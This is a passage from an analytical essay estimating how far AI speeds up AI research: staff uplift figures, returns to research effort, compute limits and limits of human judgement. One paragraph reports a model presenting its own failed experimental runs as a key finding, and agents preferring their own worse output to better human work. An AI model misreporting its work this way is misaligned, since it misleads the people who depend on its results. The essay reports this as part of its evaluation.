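The uplift hardly depends on whether code can replace other work. If code is of little use without other work, researchers whose coding gets faster will shift time to that other work. Their code output would then rise eightfold only if coding had become vastly faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, they will spend more time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

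Kwa considers the top row implausible, since researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. But σ could be lower, since Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for a related trade-off, between code and the human work that follows it. With σ at 0.25, an eightfold rise would require coding to be about 270 times as fast. If that is absurd, perhaps σ is higher at Anthropic, or perhaps its staff produce more code than is useful for research. They might do so because it is fun, because the company publicises the figure, or because much of the code goes into products.

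Kwa adjusts the estimate for some of these objections. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and allowing for this lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI-written code may also be wordier. In METR's first trial, developers allowed to use AI added perhaps 1.83 times as many lines per task, though with only ten developers the true figure could be between 1.22 and 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4 times as much code. Combined with the correction for low-stakes code, this gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

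Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain the recent rise. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, output per person was 2.5 times its old level. It rose to 5.8 and then 8.0 times that level in the next two quarters, though the newer models don't seem much wordier. This answers the wordiness objection well, but it doesn't address code that hardly anyone needs. METR staff, for example, have used agents to build a viewer that shows how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, which nobody would have written by hand.

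Nate Rush, who also works at METR, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. Rush calculates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, there is only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also doubts that everyone counted as a contributor is doing research.

Other errors could make the estimate too low. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything besides coding, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5. That seems possible, but an estimate that falls to 1.6 under two modest corrections can't establish that the uplift is above 2. Anthropic could narrow the range by having people judge how much of a sample of its new code was worth writing.

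### The dispute over a fourfold gain

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. In it, the company reported that its staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain, and said this was consistent with its experience of the model. According to METR, the figure came from a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace chat service.

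In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes the 4x figure. Taken literally, it would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every employee did all their work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, four times as fast. Greenblatt guesses that the multiplier is 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

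Greenblatt doesn't have a measurement either, and calls the guess imprecise. The stronger argument is that nobody outside Anthropic knows what the poll asked. An employee might have estimated how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI. The researcher with the website would answer 3.9 to that question, even if her work had gained very little value. Or the employee might have estimated how many extra colleagues would be as useful as AI. That also gives a higher number, because four people usually get less done than one person working at four times the speed. So the staff's 4 and Greenblatt's 1.55 could both be correct answers to different questions.

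An increase in staff output also produces a smaller increase in the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt assumes that the pace of algorithmic research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and experiment compute to the power 0.45, and that this research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs accounting for the rest. On these assumptions, with compute unchanged, the rival estimates have the following effects.

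| Estimate of staff uplift | Uplift | Pace of algorithmic research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |

The exponents are uncertain, and Greenblatt finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. Still, the table shows how Kwa's estimate can fit with Anthropic's statement, in the same system card, that AI had left it "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Anthropic also estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If that means a 40-fold uplift, Greenblatt thinks the estimate is far too high and would expect progress to double with an uplift of about 5.3-fold.

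### Higher output and accelerating output

None of these figures by itself shows a self-sustaining loop. Suppose AI makes every researcher 2.5 times as productive and then never improves. In the standard model of research, progress speeds up at once, but researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so the growth rate falls back to what it was. If r is 1, software ends up 2.5 times as good as it would otherwise have been. For a company whose growing staff had been doubling the quality of its software every year, this is a lead of about sixteen months, which would be valuable but would not grow.

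For the loop to feed itself, uplift has to keep rising as software improves, so its trend matters more than its level. In the survey, the median respondent's uplift in value rose from 1.3 to 2 in a year. As a rough estimate, if AI software became three times as efficient in that year and caused the whole rise, each 1% improvement in software raised effective research effort by about 0.4%. Under the condition for partly automated research, progress would then accelerate only if r were above about 2.5. Respondents expected uplift to rise more slowly after that, reaching 2.5 by March 2027. If it does and software efficiency triples again, the threshold for r rises to about 5.

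The same calculation gives a very different result for Anthropic's code. By Kwa's simplest formula, the uplift in research value rose from 1.58 to 2.83 as code output went from 2.5 to 8 times as much in two quarters. If software improved at the same assumed rate, effort rose slightly faster than software did, and an r of about 0.95 would be enough. Discounting all the code equally for wordiness would lower both uplifts but not change this result. The result would change if a growing share of the new code was barely useful, or if the better models owed much of their ability to extra training compute. Two quarters is also a very short record, and the percentage increase was smaller in the second than in the first.

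## Estimates of the returns to research effort

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate only if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1. No company operates without human researchers, so nobody can measure r under those conditions. Instead, people measure how much human effort past progress took and ask whether AI researchers would face similar returns.

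### Counting doublings

The easiest way to estimate r is to divide the number of times an output doubled by the number of times the effort behind it doubled. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image-recognition model to a given accuracy halved about every nine months, so training efficiency doubled 13.3 times. The number of researchers publishing on the subject doubled roughly every 13 months, or 9.2 times. Dividing 13.3 by 9.2 gives an r of 1.45, which is the figure *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports for this method.

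Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb applied a similar method to several fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and concluded that steady progress takes ever more researchers. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed that paper's data on the whole US economy. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year, while productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by only 1.41%. The ratio of productivity growth to growth in research effort is 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues calculated with a slightly different method. At 0.32, research effort has to rise almost ninefold for productivity to double.

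Research spending on computer chips has also grown, but it has produced far larger gains. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing halved about seven times for every doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, it halved about five times per doubling. These figures may be too high, because chip manufacturing also got cheaper through practice and scale. But they show that ideas can get harder to find even in a field whose r is far above 1. With an r of 5, chip makers have to keep spending more, but computing becomes 32 times cheaper each time their cumulative spending doubles.

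Dividing the growth rate of output by that of effort gives the exact value of r only if both have grown steadily for a long time. For example, if a team of fixed size starts work on a new program and improves it every month, the ratio is infinite whatever the true r, because the team's growth rate is zero.

For the chess program Stockfish, the ratio puts r on the wrong side of the threshold. Developers propose small changes to its code, and a shared network of computers tests them. Between 2013 and 2024, the program's efficiency, measured by the computing time it needs to play equally well, grew by 55% a year. The number of tests grew by 23% a year, for a ratio of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the standard model of research to about 255 measurements of the program's strength to estimate how progress responded as testing rose and fell. Their estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard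 error of 0.15.

In the same fit, λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48. Doubling the number of tests therefore makes progress only 1.31 times as fast, and each doubling of efficiency slows the program's growth by 28%. If Stockfish did its own research, these effects would nearly cancel, and each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last. After a thousandfold improvement, the program would still be growing at more than half its original rate. Growth in a loop with an r just below 1 does die out, but this could take a very long time.

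### Other kinds of software

Few fields keep records as detailed as Stockfish's. For four others, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of authors on relevant papers. They started by assuming that r probably lay between 0.03 and 37, a deliberately wide range, and narrowed it using the growth rates for each field.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Ratio of growth rates | Median r | 90% range |
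|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. Logic solvers check whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, within given limits.

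All four medians are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate has the weakest support. Its doubling time combines a paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual rule that hardware doubles every two years. Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues did this work, puts more weight on the chess estimate because the chess data are the best.

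The outputs measured also differ from the one that matters for a feedback loop. With fixed chips, the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute its models need to run, but the image-recognition figure measures how much compute it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much data a model needs. The difference between training and running models may not matter much. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the efficiency of running image-recognition models doubled every 15 months, compared with every 16 months for training them.

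Eth and Davidson start from these estimates and add a rougher one for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US grew by about 7% a year, for a ratio of 4. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because most programmers don't do research on algorithms. After adjusting for progress that the data leave out, they guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. Assuming computing power stays fixed, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

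### Language models

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI published estimates for language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimate of r is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 3.2. For image recognition they got 1.26, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.1, and for reinforcement learning their central estimate is also above 1. The interval for language models is entirely above 1, but it reflects only the uncertainty within their estimation model, and they have serious doubts about both that model and its data.

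Their second method avoids counting papers. It uses OpenAI's growth from late 2022, when the company released ChatGPT, to 2025. Ho and Whitfill put the company's compute spending at about 1.9 doublings a year and its staff at about 1.2, and they assume that language models' training efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, which means it roughly tripled. They weight compute at 0.67 and staff at 0.33, because compute took up roughly two-thirds of research spending. That gives

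r = 1.6 / (0.67 × 1.9 + 0.33 × 1.2) ≈ 0.95

This estimate is half the one based on papers for the same kind of software. OpenAI's research inputs grew very quickly, so the same progress implies lower returns to research effort.

Tadepalli estimates r for the cost of running models. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of getting a given score on graduate-level science questions from freely available models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency. Together they imply that efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year, while the staff of leading AI companies doubles 1.24 times a year, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The data cover different periods, with staff figures beginning in late 2022, price data running only from April 2024 to November 2025, and training estimates going back to about 2012. Tadepalli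 also lists Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, which starts from image recognition and has a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The central estimates cluster around 1 or slightly above it, and nearly every range includes values above and below 1. Several estimates reuse the same few measurements of progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Progress that came from compute

All these fields improved while computers got faster and cheaper. More compute lets researchers run more and larger experiments, so an estimate that counts only people overstates their contribution by including the gains from the extra experiments.

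Ho and Whitfill calculate that if research output depends on compute with an exponent of 0.67 and on labour with an exponent of 0.33, holding the number of chips fixed reduces all their estimates of r to about a third, because only the labour part can grow. The estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for image recognition. The exponents come from shares of spending, on the assumption that companies divide their budgets efficiently, and the result depends heavily on them. With the labour exponent of 0.55 that Greenblatt assumes, the language-model estimate would fall only to 1.04.

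Better software might reduce the compute that experiments need. Eth and Davidson point out that if a researcher could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. They also give a reason to expect returns to diminish faster if hardware stays fixed. Each new generation of hardware has let researchers try ideas at a scale nobody had worked at before, where the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Without new hardware, they would have to keep looking for discoveries at scales they had already explored.

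Some advances also help more at larger scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training old and new designs of language model with different amounts of compute. According to a newsletter from Epoch AI, they found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM with 10^15 calculations of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many calculations.

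Going from 6.3 to 26 requires only buying more compute, not making new discoveries. But a study that tracks the efficiency of the best models over the years would count the increase as software progress and attribute it to the researchers working at the time.

According to Tadepalli, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of about 2,700. According to Epoch AI, these are mainly the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6 over the eleven years, or about 9% a year. If only this remainder counted, and effort grew as fast as AI companies' staff has since 2022, r would be about 0.1.

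That would be too pessimistic as a forecast. A company with a fixed but enormous stock of chips would get the full benefit of a new design immediately, as it would if the transformer were discovered today, but it couldn't gain more from that design by buying more chips. Much therefore depends on how many discoveries as good as the transformer are left, and how much research it takes to find one. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that they are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already, but that a huge number of very capable AI researchers might do better.

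The experiments were small, using at most 10^18 calculations. The estimates for large models assume that the same trends continue over another 100,000-fold increase in computation. They also leave out improvements made after the main round of training, and take the contribution of better data from earlier literature.

### Progress that came from data

Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If software had improved tenfold a year, the newsletter's guess for recent progress, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two models' designs differ in several ways, but hardly enough to explain a factor of a million. The newsletter suggests that much of the measured progress came from better data.

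Companies used to train models on text from the web with little selection. They now filter it, choose the mixture carefully, and add training text written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if we count only the small model's compute. But the large model had to be trained first, so part of the gain comes from compute used earlier.

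Better data also takes work that most estimates of r don't count. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, a data supplier, has reported more than $1 billion in revenue. The people who write and check training examples are rarely listed as authors on research papers. If their number grew faster than the number of authors, total effort also grew faster than the number of authors, and the true r is lower than the estimate.

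A loop could still work once AI took over the research. Ho and Whitfill note that models can check and filter data, write more varied problems, and help build the practice environments in which other models learn. If AI can do that work as well as people, the loop improves the data too. If better data requires human experts or records of the real world, estimates that credit all past progress to software researchers are too optimistic.

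### Progress that the estimates miss

Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main round of training, when companies teach a model to reason through problems, tune it for particular jobs and build harnesses for it. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that these improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as the gain from better training methods. If the two gains multiply, efficiency doubles twice as often, and r could be up to twice as high. However, Anthropic gave no reasoning for the figure. Work on these improvements has also expanded a great deal, and if it grew faster than other research, r would rise by less.

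Nobody knows how fast AI software has been improving. Estimates collected in one newsletter range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some studies pick a level of ability and track how much less compute later models need to reach it, which leaves only a handful of models to compare. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the gain over a year would be more than 200-million-fold. The newsletter's author also worked on the threefold estimate behind several values of r, the returns to research effort, but now guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

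With Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, these guesses give very different values of r.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Doublings a year | r with growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 3.4 |

The uncertainty about progress alone is therefore enough to put r on either side of 1, before anyone argues about how to measure effort.

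The estimates could also be too low because better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run. A very capable researcher may contribute more than any number of weak ones. Ho and Whitfill remark that unlimited copies of GPT-2 would do little for science. Eth and Davidson guess that counting new abilities could double r again. But measuring progress by how intelligent models are could instead lower r, because intelligence might appear to improve much more slowly than efficiency.

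Tadepalli estimates a second kind of return, for the share of research tasks that AI can do, instead of converting ability into numbers of researchers. The estimate uses METR's measure of the longest tasks a model can complete half of the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Since 2023, this length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Working out how much research this lets AI take over also requires knowing how much research time goes into tasks of each length.

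Tadepalli's main estimate is that each doubling lets AI take over 60% of the work that only people could do before. The returns on this measure are 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% figure comes from only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours. Using all tasks longer than an hour would lower it to about 30%. The tasks are also mostly well-defined exercises in software and related fields, and AI research may contain more long, vague problems.

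### Counting researchers

The number of authors is a poor measure of effort, partly because it depends on how the field is defined. The image-recognition estimate counts people who published on both computer vision and deep learning, a group that, by the growth rates above, grew nearly 600-fold in ten years. If the relevant group were instead a wider field that grew 30-fold, it would have doubled 4.9 times rather than 9.2, and r would be 2.7 rather than 1.45. Estimates for new fields are especially sensitive to this choice because those fields start with so few people.

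Measures of research effort can also omit people whose ideas the measured group uses. Transformers contain residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network and owe a lot to work on computer vision, but a count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed them. OpenAI's staff figures similarly leave out the academics whose ideas the company uses. Ho and Whitfill expect that academic effort has grown more slowly than effort inside companies, so including it would raise r. But outside ideas may contribute less if they stop working at the scale of the leading companies' models.

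Growth in headcount can also overstate the growth in effort, because the people who join a booming field may be less productive than those already in it. Progress may itself attract researchers, in which case the estimate mixes this effect with the effect of researchers on progress. Erdil and colleagues found no way to separate the two, even for Stockfish.

Erdil and colleagues also reanalyzed data on the US economy, where research effort and productivity both rose smoothly. As a result, 67 years of data provided only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. The data couldn't rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Hardly anyone believes that, so the result mostly reflects the limits of the data. For Stockfish, where testing rose and fell more irregularly, they did find statistically significant evidence that effort mattered.

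Another reason for caution is that the median fitted λ for image recognition is 1.4, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is sound even where the separate values aren't.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think more statistical analysis of the same historical records will add little, and propose experiments instead. One set would measure how much progress comes from data, for example by training models with old and new algorithms on old and new data. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, past growth in compute would explain less of the progress, and the estimates of r would need a smaller correction. A third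 would check whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones.

Testing whether an idea works at the scale of the best models requires training a model of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers would cost less if they worked with small models, but researchers who are short of compute for a few months may not have time to find the workarounds they would find in a few years.

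Gundlach and colleagues have come closest to the third experiment by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations, though only at small scale. In a later newsletter, Epoch AI still recommended trying larger versions of this work and testing what happens when researchers run short of compute. The NanoGPT speedrun keeps the chips and the target fixed, which removes some of the difficulty of telling better software from bigger computers. Estimating r from it would also require knowing how much time and compute the contestants spent, including on failed ideas.

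### What this means for a developer's tools

None of these estimates concerns a developer's own tools. Stockfish is the closest parallel, because its developers also make many small changes to an existing program and test whether each one helps. The program improved suddenly in 2020, when they added a small neural network to judge positions, much as a new model can restart progress on a harness. But the comparison is limited because a chess rating has no fixed maximum, each test game takes little compute, and a stronger Stockfish doesn't help anyone write the next change.

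A comparable record for coding tools would have to keep the model the same, track an output without a ceiling, such as the number of tasks an agent completes between failures, and include the hours that people and agents spent improving the tools. Ben Sghaier and colleagues met the first condition by testing 35 harness releases with the same model. Scores didn't rise significantly, so if the developers were trying to raise them, r was close to zero over those releases, however much work they did.

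We can calculate r directly for the earlier example of a developer who adds tools in rounds. Going from 33 to 58 hours of cumulative tool-building lets her do about 20% more work, which gives an r of roughly 0.33. The next 22 hours add less than 8%, for an r of 0.23. r keeps falling towards zero because her tools can speed up only half of her work. The estimates for whole fields assume a constant r. That assumption is more reasonable for a field, where thousands of researchers can change any part of the software, than for one developer who can change only the harness.

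An r slightly above 1 wouldn't be enough for her loop to accelerate, because she still has to notice problems and judge the fixes herself. The threshold is also above 1 for a company where AI does only part of the research.

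## Compute, data, human judgement and time as limits

An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if nothing besides research effort limits progress. AI systems doing research would also need chips for experiments, time to run them, and data to train on. For now, they also need people for the tasks they can't do. Chan and colleagues review these limits and find mixed or indirect evidence on most of them.

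### Compute for experiments

If AI could do all the research, a company's workforce would grow enormously, but it would have to share the same stock of chips for its experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. On one set of research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that equals one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level models would cost no more to run than today's, but even a hundredth of it, 200,000 researchers, would far exceed the thousands of people that leading companies now employ.

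How much more researchers would discover with AI tools depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, written σ. It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, the company uses 2% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 0.5% more, because extra compute is a poor replacement for people. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

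When labour and compute have equal weight, the usual formula is

research effort = [0.5 × K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5 × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is compute and L is labour. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. Suppose K and L both start at 1, and K stays there while labour grows. The table shows how many times research effort rises.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
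|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

At σ = 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so if labour grows tenfold and compute stays the same, nine-tenths of the researchers have nothing to do. The values in the bottom three rows are fairly close together with ten times the labour but far apart with a thousand times. Experience with a moderately larger staff is therefore a poor guide to what millions of AI researchers could do.

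Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress would accelerate if AI could fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, the same correction Ho and Whitfill made for fixed chips. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of people would also make accelerating progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

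Even with a ceiling, research effort could rise several hundredfold at σ = 0.9 before levelling off, which would allow a dramatic but finite burst of progress.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research budgets between wages and compute from 2014 to 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research spending. They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Labour and compute therefore look like strong substitutes, since at that value a company that can buy compute at half the price uses six times as much per researcher.

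But the companies may have bought more compute because useful experiments were getting bigger. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about how a training method works in a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version of the analysis that measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. By this measure, the price of compute rose relative to wages instead of falling. If each calculation becomes ten times cheaper but a leading training run needs a hundred times as many, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if people can't replace experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable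 from zero.

The same companies' spending supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu don't settle which version is right. If the version that ignores the size of training runs were correct, taking that size into account shouldn't have changed the estimate much, but the estimate changed completely. The version that includes it relies on weaker data. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

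Better software doesn't necessarily relieve a shortage of compute. Suppose a company discovers how to train a model of a given quality with half the compute. Experiments at the old level of quality now need half as much compute, but the company also uses the discovery to train a better leading model. If experiments have to match that model, the company can run no more of them than before.

A lab could run more experiments if small ones were enough. Researchers already use scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's size, data, training compute and performance, to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. If they can rely on experiments a thousandth of the full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. AI researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating for this to keep relieving the compute shortage, since a one-time gain would raise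 the limit only once. The evidence on how well small tests work is mixed. Karpathy's agent found improvements on a 12-layer model that also worked on a 24-layer one, but both models were small. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a small test would have correctly shown that transformers beat the older LSTM design, but it would have greatly underestimated the margin.

Researchers could also choose their experiments better. In Karpathy's two-day run, about one experiment in 35 produced an improvement. If a model could have ruled out half of the failures in advance without losing any successes, the same compute would have produced nearly twice as many improvements, as long as there were enough ideas to test. Ruling out every failure would have produced about 35 times as many. Chan and colleagues add that some advances need no large experiments. For instance, when an agent finds a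 faster way to do exactly the same calculation, nobody has to train a leading model to check it.

A developer runs into a small version of the compute limit when her agents write fixes faster than her test machines can check them.

### Data and feedback from outside

Companies have trained models mostly on text from the internet, but Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People can write more examples, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a model that is already better than they are.

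In mathematics and programming, companies have partly avoided this limit. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. More compute then produces more training data, though companies still need problems with reliable checks. The method also suits much of AI research, because an agent can change some training code and measure the effect within minutes.

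Other fields have no such quick check. An agent that proposes a new drug has to wait while people make it, test it on cells and eventually give it to patients, whose recovery may depend on many factors besides the drug. If each result takes a month, an agent can learn from only twelve successive results a year, while an agent that gets one every five minutes can learn from about 100,000. Running many drug tests side by side provides more data but doesn't shorten the wait before the next round.

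In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones offers a way to compare AI's effect across fields. The effect depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The same AI model might speed up software design a great deal and cancer research only slightly.

Some qualities of an AI model take much longer to measure than others. A company can measure prediction error in minutes, but it may need months to learn whether a model gives sound business advice. If its research loop improves only what it can measure quickly, the company could report accelerating progress on benchmarks while its customers notice much less improvement.

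A developer can run tests and learn within minutes whether a new feature works, but she needs weeks of customer feedback to learn whether anyone wants it.

### Human judgement

It is especially hard to check automatically whether a research question is worth asking, or which of twenty results deserves attention. Epoch AI has tested how well models do such work by giving them tasks its own staff do regularly, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Graders compare each result with a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model.

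*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

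The agents also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious weakness in a feedback loop, because an agent that can't recognise better work will keep the wrong changes wherever no test can show which changes are better.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, which used earlier models, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a graph too cluttered to read easily.

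A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI saves 65% of the work, since somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. But the gain may come suddenly once a model is good enough that nobody has to check its work. This has already happened with a basic chart-making exercise, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

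Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that is closer to the research loop. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The test covered a single method, and most human researchers wouldn't have invented it either. Still, the result fits Prime Intellect's experience that agents combined known methods well but made no progress when every idea had to be new.

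Models may also be able to judge research well. Chan and colleagues cite *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, as evidence that models sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which ideas will work. They also cite Anthropic's finding that models sometimes choose better next steps. One automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

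These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's. Past experiments show which methods beat their rivals on a benchmark, so a company can score a model's predictions against those results and train it to do better. Nobody has comparable answers for which finding in a new set of data matters most. A model that is good only at prediction could still be very useful to a company. Other models could generate thousands of mostly unoriginal ideas, and the company could use its experiment compute to test the few that the prediction model rates most promising.

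*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work, treating the new decisions in a task as the part that AI can't speed up. It borrows computer scientist Fred Brooks's 1986 distinction between accidental complexity, such as awkward tools, and essential complexity, which belongs to the problem itself. On this account, AI removes the accidental complexity and leaves people with the essential complexity. The argument is weak in assuming that AI won't learn to make the new decisions too. How quickly it will is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no usable evidence on how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, because productivity studies rarely report the change in capability in a form that fits their model.

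A developer faces the same limit when she decides which of her agent's mistakes deserves a rule and whether the rule is any good.

### Whether the weakest link governs progress

Even if AI takes over nearly all research tasks, the few it can't do may determine the pace of research. The economist Charles Jones, whose equation underlies most models of the research loop, makes this argument with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). If every task is necessary, making AI better at the tasks it already does adds less and less to output, because the remaining tasks increasingly limit it.

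Suppose AI does 90% of equally important tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output then follows Amdahl's law. Making AI 1% more productive raises output by 0.9% at first, but by only 0.08% once AI is 100 times as productive.

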